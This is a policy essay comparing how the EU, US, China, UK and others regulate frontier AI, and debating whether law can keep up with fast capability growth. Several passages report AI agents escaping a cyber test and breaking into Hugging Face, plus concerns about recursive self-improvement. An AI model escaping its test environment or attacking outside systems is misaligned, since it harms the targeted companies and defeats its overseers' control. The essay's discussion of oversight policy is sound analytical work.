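| US, federal | No binding duties for frontier models | Tests models if developers agree | No specific power to stop a dangerous release | Orders change quickly but may not last; Congress has passed no law |
| US, states | Large developers above $10^{26}$ operations; California's law includes internal use | Companies publish frameworks and report some incidents | Modest penalties; no power to order a shutdown | California reviews its law yearly, but only legislators can change it |
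| UK | No frontier AI law, though its institute studies dangerous capabilities | Tests many unreleased models if developers agree | Can only advise | New guidance within weeks; no bill after two years |
| Japan | AI in general, with no specific duties for frontier models | Can ask for information, but cannot fine a company that refuses | Advice and public pressure | Cabinet can revise the national plan |
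| Canada | Voluntary code for companies that sign it | No routine access to frontier models | Privacy and criminal law only | Code is easy to change; the only bill lapsed |

No jurisdiction does well on all four questions. The EU comes closest in its written rules, because the same office can demand information about a model and restrict its sale.

### What brings a company under the rules

To decide what to regulate, the EU and the American states look first at how much computation was used to train a model, while China looks first at whether a service is offered to the public. The UK, Japan and Canada rely mostly on companies to cooperate voluntarily. All of these approaches miss some models that companies use only internally, though California's law goes furthest in covering them.

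Jurisdictions that classify models by training computation also set different thresholds. A developer that trains a model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations has to notify the European Commission and normally takes on the systemic-risk duties. California's SB 53 does not apply to that model because its threshold is twice as high. The model also falls below South Korea's threshold, which is the same as California's. Schwab and colleagues explain that a model in South Korea must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity to be covered.

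### Testers without powers

The British and American testing institutes see models before release but cannot order a developer to change one. California can seek penalties but depends largely on companies' own accounts of their models. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions and found that 11 had set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on an evaluation's findings.

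This separation exists partly because governments can often set up a testing institute without passing a law. But when testers find a serious problem, they have to persuade someone else to act, either the developer or an authority that has never examined the model. China's internet regulator avoids this difficulty because it receives test results and can refuse a launch, although the tests mostly concern content.

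### Why some binding rules arrive quickly

Guidance is usually quicker to write than law, but China has also produced binding rules fast, partly because it had a system to build on. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) lists earlier Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, from 2022, and on synthetic media, from 2023. The 2022 rules required companies to file their algorithms with the regulator, so officials could extend a familiar procedure to chatbots. The European Commission, by contrast, had to create a new office and recruit specialists.

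Other governments have used existing systems in a similar way. Schwab and colleagues found 55 provisions in guidance from bodies with enforcement powers, and 15 of them came from four documents for the financial sector. Banks already answer to financial supervisors, so they have reason to follow such guidance even without a new law. But these systems were designed to catch specific harms, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported to anyone.

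### The delay in numbers

The time horizon gives a rough idea of how far AI can advance while lawmakers work. If a delay lasts $d$ days and horizons double every $T$ days, the number of doublings $n$ and the growth in the horizon are

$$n = \frac{d}{T}, \qquad \text{growth} = 2^n$$

The table uses METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months for the whole history of the AI Act and the more recent figure of four months for the shorter periods. The dates for SB 53 come from *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules and compliance cases.

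| Period | Days | Doublings | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal (21 April 2021) to enforcement powers over general-purpose AI (2 August 2026) | 1,929 | 9 to 10 | 500- to 1,000-fold |
| AI Act, from entry into force (1 August 2024) to the same powers | 731 | 6 | 64-fold |
| SB 53, from signature (29 September 2025) to taking effect (1 January 2026) | 94 | 0.8 | 1.7-fold |
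| China's framework, from version 2.0 (15 September 2025) to 3.0 (14 September 2026) | 364 | 3 | 8-fold |

The 1,929 days include the years in which the EU negotiated rules for hiring, policing and many other uses of AI. The 731 days better measure how long the EU took to put agreed rules on general-purpose models into practice. For the last year of that period, or three doublings, the duties applied but nobody could enforce them.

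California needed only 94 days for the comparable step, but it required less and used an existing state office to receive incident reports. The 94 days also leave out the political work. California took about 15 months, or nearly four doublings, to get a frontier law into force after Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in September 2024.

These numbers do not measure risk, since a 64-fold longer time horizon does not make a model 64 times as dangerous. They also do not show how outdated a rule is, because a general duty to assess risks can outlast the tests companies use to fulfil it.

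The growth rate is uncertain too. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached the limit of METR's tasks, so applying the four-month rate to later months is an extrapolation. The result is also sensitive to the rate. If the time horizon doubled every 89 days, as METR estimates for the period since 2024, it would have doubled about eight times in the EU's 731 days, growing roughly 300-fold.

China could revise its framework within a year partly because it is not binding, so its drafters did not have to settle who could be fined or how a company could appeal. The difference in speed between China and the EU is smaller for binding measures. China's rules on human-like chatbots and the EU's Omnibus each took about two doublings to go from draft to taking effect, although the Omnibus mainly postponed duties, which is easier to agree on than imposing them.

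### How ready are 24 countries?

Comparing jurisdictions by one famous law can mislead. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) propose judging a government's whole collection of laws, institutions, funding and guidance. They apply this approach to eight jurisdictions, including the EU, China, the US, the UK and Japan. However, they assess only the written provisions, not how well officials enforce them or whether they reduce harm.

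A larger study, published in November 2026, covers 24 countries, including China and every member of the G7. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led it for the World Internet Conference, with a writing group from the Conference and Chinese research institutions. The researchers used public information to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. From the answers, they placed each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, and treated the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

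| Area | Ratings in the top two tiers | Least common arrangement (countries out of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to implement policy (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registers of AI systems, audits and detection of unusual activity (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders (7) |
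| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Limits on what systems may do and how they are deployed (5) |
| Accountability, including for agents and open models | 27% | Governance of data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Countries have made more progress in setting up institutions than in testing AI or checking what companies do. But even on institutions, only seven countries had stable arrangements for resources and implementation. The EU's AI Office also has difficulty with resources and implementation.

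A high rating can be fairly easy to get. Sixteen countries reached the top two tiers for setting and updating standards, which tied with monitoring risks for the best result on any indicator. But a country could reach the second tier without having updated a standard since 2024, if it had adopted an international AI standard, taken part in the committee that writes such standards and published a plan for future work. The rating is therefore weak evidence of whether a country can revise its rules in time.

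Some of the study's ratings depend on enforcement as well as written rules. To reach either of the top two tiers for laws and policies, a country needed a record of officials investigating, questioning or penalising the maker of a specific AI product. But a single case was enough, and the researchers did not measure whether such action made anyone safer.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh marked an arrangement as absent if they found no public evidence of it, which may disadvantage countries that publish less. They also left out general cybersecurity rules that do not mention AI, even though such rules may require a company to report an attack by an AI agent. France, Germany and Italy all received credit for the same EU law. The researchers did not combine the ratings into national scores, so the study does not show whether China, for example, is better prepared than the UK.

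### What 20 jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues, researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, looked more closely at legal texts in an August 2026 working paper. They covered 20 jurisdictions that they judged had no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan and Canada. They searched 101 laws, strategies and guidance documents for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they found none.

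Of the 382 provisions found, 85 were in binding law, including 26 in the EU and 18 in Brazil. Half of the jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, though France and Germany are subject to the EU's.

The weakness is clearest in evaluation, where only six of the 136 provisions were legally binding. Ninety let organisations assess themselves and 30 allowed for an independent assessor, with some offering both. Most did not specify what result would count as a failure. According to the paper's summary, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed results also include an article of South Korea's AI law.

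Reporting rules were incomplete as well. Of 27 provisions on serious incidents, only three gave both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two were from the EU and the third applied to Brazilian courts. No jurisdiction had a binding duty to report near misses, and none had a body whose job was to combine reports from different companies. A regulator might therefore receive every report the law requires and still not notice that several companies' models were failing in the same way.

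The number of provisions is a poor guide to how strictly a country regulates AI. The UK had 12 binding provisions and South Korea had eight, but all of the UK's were in two laws on online safety and crime, and none of those imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The count also depends on how lawmakers divide a text into sections, because the researchers normally made one record per section.

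There are other reasons for caution. Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. They used Anthropic's Claude to help with about 80% of the records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

The mapping measures what the texts require, not what companies do. The researchers found no binding provisions in Japan, but a Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan may therefore have more influence over companies at home than its laws suggest. It is less clear whether an American developer would treat the same guidance as an order.

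## Arguments over whether regulation can follow fast-moving capabilities

The gaps in every jurisdiction's rules may be faults that better laws could repair, or they may show that no legislature can keep up with a technology that changes this fast. The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. AI capabilities change within months.
2. Laws take years.
3. Rules written for today's systems fail on tomorrow's.
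4. Regulation therefore cannot keep up.

Some policymakers accept much of this argument. In a New York Times report that The Indian Express reprinted in September 2026, Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who worked on technology policy under former prime minister Keir Starmer, said that governments think in years, not weeks or months.

The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that regulators have to follow capabilities. They might instead follow how people use AI or how companies manage it.

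### Does harm spread as fast as capability?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that rapid advances in AI capabilities do not bring equally rapid economic and social effects. It distinguishes four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies build products with it; people decide to use those products; and the technology spreads through the economy as organisations change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades because each stage can only move so fast.

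Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Offices are also slow to adopt AI. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. If harm grows as AI use spreads, a law on AI in hospitals or hiring could take three years and still arrive before most of the harm it addresses.

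This argument is much less reassuring about deliberate attacks. In AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and they want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse. But they blame slow federal policymaking for the lack of such investment, so resilience, like regulation, needs a government that works faster.

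Slow adoption also does not protect against unreleased models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer could use the main model involved. Consumer products can also spread quickly, since nobody has to reorganise a company to use a chatbot. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter in which Narayanan and Kapoor develop their essay, grants that AI companions and "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise. It adds that other harms, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, had not materialised in the way many had predicted.

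Narayanan (2026) makes a further exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying the framework is correct unless and until something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast makes this exception harder to dismiss. But Kapoor and colleagues report that in their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote.

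Legislators therefore seem to have years to deal with AI in most workplaces, but perhaps only months to deal with cyberattacks or with models that developers use internally.

### Does law always take years?

Law does not always take years. California's SB 53 took effect 94 days after the governor signed it, and New York and Illinois soon passed similar laws. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold through a delegated act.

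Legislators can also set deadlines for regulators. According to Kornbluh, Senator Mark Kelly's proposal would give technical, security and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs work under a similar system of biosafety levels.

Kornbluh's idea of default rules would give such deadlines more force. She cites Congress's regulation of hazardous waste, where a 1984 law would have banned the disposal of certain wastes on land if the Environmental Protection Agency had missed its deadlines for setting standards. Companies normally gain time when a regulator is late, but if a strict default is about to take effect, they have a reason to want the regulator to finish. For AI, however, Congress would have to write the default years before anyone knew which models it would apply to.

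The executive branch can act faster still. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #175*, complains that the government had set a precedent for ordering a model taken down at 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A government can evidently move faster than a developer releases models, but it is much harder to do so while giving reasons, hearing the other side and treating every company alike.

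Pessimists can also reply that the laws that passed quickly did so because they required little. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports that California's and New York's laws would have been bolder without opposition from groups such as Leading the Future, a political fund whose supporters include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman.

The FRONTIER Act had a similar problem. Lori Trahan approached Jay Obernolte on the House floor the day she read Anthropic's April warning about Mythos, and they soon had a draft, but five months later no vote was in sight. According to The Indian Express, some colleagues wanted to wait until after the midterm elections, others did not want to restrict an industry that Trump favoured, and companies lobbied hard.

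Writing the bill took less time than the rest of the legislative process. Laws take years mainly when someone powerful objects, and developers have the most reason to fight the rules that would restrict them most. The pessimists' claim that regulation cannot keep up is therefore too strong as a general rule about law, but close to the truth for strict federal rules on frontier models.

### Can a rule outlast the systems it was written for?

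Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when legislators adopted the AI Act, "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do". If that includes agents that attack other companies, legislators could hardly have written a rule about them.

However, a law can require a company to follow a process, such as assessing severe risks before each release, without naming specific capabilities. The company then applies that process to whatever it has built. The Colorado Politics opinion article *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026) recommends that Congress set durable principles and leave testing methods to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, because Congress will not write technical requirements fast enough.

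But someone still has to judge whether a company's assessment is good enough. Kornbluh puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would have private organisations check companies' safety claims. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that the risks of AI are too varied for one licensing body, which would also hold too much power. Private checking would ease the staff shortage, but auditors who want repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient.

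Duties to disclose incidents also go out of date slowly, because they apply regardless of which model was involved. Senator Mark Warner objects in The Straits Times' *I'm not a doomer* that such rules apply only after the event. That is true of a single incident, but a report on one failure can help prevent the next. If the law had required a prompt report on OpenAI's RubyGems incident in May 2026, and a regulator had acted on it, OpenAI might have had to fix its test environments before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

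Liability rules can adapt to new capabilities without being rewritten. Kornbluh reports that a bill by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would make developers pay for reasonably foreseeable injuries. What counts as foreseeable changes with experience. After July 2026, for example, a developer would find it hard to claim that nobody could have expected agents to escape from a cyber test. But the first victim of a new kind of failure has a weaker case. The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot fully deter it from taking such risks.

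These duties can last, but the triggers that determine who must comply become outdated much sooner, as the AI Act's computing threshold shows. Legislators could therefore put the duties in the statute and let an agency update the triggers, though this works only if the agency actually updates them.

### How much evidence should come first?

Some critics of early regulation worry more about legislating in ignorance than about speed. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, takes Narayanan and Kapoor to mean that laws against catastrophic harm from future AI would be premature and aim at the wrong targets. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

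In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that policy should rest on evidence, but object to demands for a high standard of proof before any regulation. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking was harmful, which delayed rules that would have saved lives. The evidence on AI is also skewed, because companies choose much of what outsiders see, and researchers study familiar and easily measured harms more than unprecedented ones.

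They conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to make risks easier to find and study. They list 15 goals for this, including registers of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues take a similar position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want policies that produce evidence, such as incentives to test models before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for independent researchers. A researcher who looks for flaws in a model may be breaking the company's terms of use, and could lose access or be sued.

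Bommasani now works with Narayanan and Kapoor, who also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal of policy. There is much less dispute over rules that would gather evidence. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in *Import AI 405* why such rules appeal to people who disagree about the future. He expects powerful AI soon but worries about policies that make sense only if he is right, whereas measurement by third parties is useful either way.

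The disagreement that remains is about costly measures, such as blocking a release. A simple calculation shows why one standard of evidence should not apply to everything. Suppose a rule costs $C$ a year and, with probability $p$, prevents a harm of size $L$ that year. The rule is worth its cost if

$$p \times L > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

California's SB 53 treats $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. A reporting duty that costs companies $1 million a year is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing that much damage, while a restriction that costs them $100 million needs more than a 10% chance. Someone can therefore consistently support the reporting duty on weak evidence while demanding strong evidence for the restriction.

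The formula cannot settle the argument over recursive self-improvement, because the two sides disagree about both $p$ and $L$. For example, some readers found METR's study of Anthropic so alarming that they described feeling physically ill, according to *Iron Makes Iron* in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball now works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. Others pointed to Anthropic's heavy redactions or its fast-growing spending on computing power. More disclosure could resolve part of that dispute, which is another reason to start with rules that produce evidence.

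### What 29 European experts expected

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked policymakers, academics, think tanks and a few people from industry about the future of AI governance in Europe. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements among experts. Of the 203 people invited, 22 answered the first round in April and May 2024 and 19 answered the second. In total, 29 different people took part.

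In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that over the next ten years AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps. Nobody thought this unlikely, and 86% considered it undesirable. While 86% wanted robust global governance by the end of the decade, only 28% expected it.

The 81% is a weak basis for a forecast. It represents the views of 18 people, only about one in nine of those invited took part in that round, and just two respondents came from industry. They also answered before most of the AI Act applied. The statement is a prediction of "regulatory gaps", which is much milder than saying that regulation cannot work. One respondent disputed the general idea that law has to lag behind technology, arguing that regulation sets out values that new technologies must conform to.

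The second round is more useful because its 18 participants were asked what would help the AI Act keep up. Enough money and staff for enforcement was rated important by 84%, and updates through delegated and implementing acts by 78%. Only 61% gave that rating to a technology-neutral definition of AI, although drafters often rely on neutral wording to make laws last. Continued reliance on industry self-regulation, which in the question's wording included codes of practice, was opposed by 80%.

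The panel expected governments to fall behind but did not conclude that they should leave regulation to companies. Ojanen and colleagues infer that a law's durability depends less on its wording than on whether politicians keep funding its enforcement. This is plausible, and the AI Office's small staff lends it some support, but a panel with so few industry members might be expected to favour stronger regulators.

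### Slowing AI down

Developers could also give lawmakers more time by slowing down. AI company employees published a letter about this in July 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He also called for outside evaluators to check that companies kept their commitments, and for coordination within the industry and between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Mondaq. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio later went further and asked workers at frontier companies to consider leaving.

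Some companies have paused parts of their work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in August. OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after further incidents with its agents, but it had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December.

On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If time horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of the doubling period. The delay may be long enough to fix a security problem, but it gives lawmakers very little extra time.

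Amodei called a six-week wait "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company therefore has little reason to wait much longer by itself. Developers could agree to slow down together, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow exemption for coordination on safety.

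Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that they could be "moat digging", or creating barriers to new competitors.

A bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers gave critics another reason for distrust. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the leaked draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release. A company can sincerely want rules and still prefer the ones that suit it. But Ferguson's objection is more persuasive against licences and paperwork, which large companies can most easily afford, than against a limit on how fast the largest developers may advance. Such a limit would, if anything, help smaller rivals catch up.

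Congress could impose the same limit on everyone, so companies would not need an agreement or an exemption. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei's November essay proposes a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work.

The effect would grow as AI research became more automated. A 90-day wait would let at most about four generations of models a year each help build the next, however quickly a company could train them. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. Older models and human researchers could keep working during the wait, so the rule would slow this feedback loop without stopping progress.

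Ball would support a law to keep people in control of how companies develop AI. He objects to measures that treat all use of AI in AI research as dangerous, because developers have long used AI this way. Broad limits could also hold back economic growth and fields such as medicine. A waiting period is closer to what he accepts than a ban, because it gives people time to study each model before it contributes to the next.

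The White House has refused to slow AI down. Trump called warnings about AI's risks to humanity a "hoax" and supporters of a slowdown "treasonists", Hindustan Times reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hasty regulation would make the US lose the race with China and that AI companies should police themselves. Eight in ten Americans support regulation even if it slows innovation, according to the same report, so the refusal may become harder to sustain.

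The Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* raises the practical objection that people around the world are improving AI in ways the United States cannot control and can already download advanced Chinese models. Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available, and criticise those who rely on slower progress as the main way to keep society safe. A slowdown would still help with the newest and least understood models, which only a few companies can train. But a pause of more than a few weeks seems to require a law or an enforceable agreement, so it would depend on politicians who have been slow to regulate.

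### Should countries without frontier developers regulate only use?

Most governments could not order a slowdown even if they wanted one. Anton Leicht argues that the AI governance community has misjudged what countries without a frontier developer can achieve, and that these countries should regulate the use of AI instead. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his case, the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the AI Act, and political pressure could undermine enforcement against American companies. He also argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that Europe's earlier technology rules spread abroad partly because few people paid attention to them, while AI now attracts much more attention.

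French president Emmanuel Macron made a related point in early 2025, saying that if the Americans and Chinese had all the leading companies, Europe might have the best regulations in the world but "won't be regulating anything". Leicht's advice also fits the evidence that AI spreads slowly through workplaces. A country that regulated hospitals, banks and employers would be addressing the part of the problem where legislators have the most time.

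However, rules on use cannot replace all rules on models. Schwab and colleagues explain that whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, while people can make the images wherever the model is available. A country that regulates only its own users has to catch offenders one by one. It also has no protection from an agent that escapes from a test abroad and attacks a local company.

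Evidence from Brussels also partly contradicts Leicht. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents to the European Commission and answered its formal questions, so a jurisdiction without a frontier developer can obtain information from American companies. The EU has not yet shown that it can make them change a model or pay a fine. It is also a market of 27 countries, so its experience is weak evidence of what Canada or Japan could demand alone.

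### Is there still time to legislate?

*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the window for a federal law before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". The Democrats then won both houses, but METR's report on Anthropic convinced some people that no law could arrive in time.

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued on its current path. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) quote him in *Policy can still work on short timelines* and say that some people concerned about AI safety had given up on legislation. In the lead article, Shakeel Hashim calls this defeatist and premature. He thinks the prospects in Congress are poor if only a few months remain, but sees the states, especially California, as the best hope for quick action.

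The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks people underestimate how quickly Congress can move. She also points out that giving up on laws and treaties leaves only the option of persuading AI companies to slow down voluntarily, which she calls "a terrible plan". The pauses of 2026 were short, which supports her view.

Hashim expects that California could pass a law early in 2027, but it normally wouldn't apply until January 2028, after the year Christiano was discussing. But a one-in-three estimate leaves a two-thirds chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year, and a law that applies from 2028 could then still matter. Giving up would be justified only if someone were almost certain of the shorter timeline.

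Congress can also do some things that Trump would find hard to veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests adding money for federal testing to the bills that fund the government and the military. Committees could also make company staff testify under oath about which models their companies are training, how much computing power they are using and whether they have withheld embarrassing test results. Hearings could begin within weeks and would reduce the information gap that makes good rules hard to write, though they would not restrain anyone.

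Wiblin does not think these steps are enough. He expects that Congress will overrule Trump only after another shock at least as great as the attack on Hugging Face, and wants people to draft careful laws now, before it happens. Afterwards, the public might want to punish AI companies, many legislators would know little about the subject, and a simple slogan such as "ban superintelligence" could win out over a workable definition.

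Preparing in advance could make a law passed in a crisis much better, but it would do less to speed up its passage. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, but by early December neither house had passed it.
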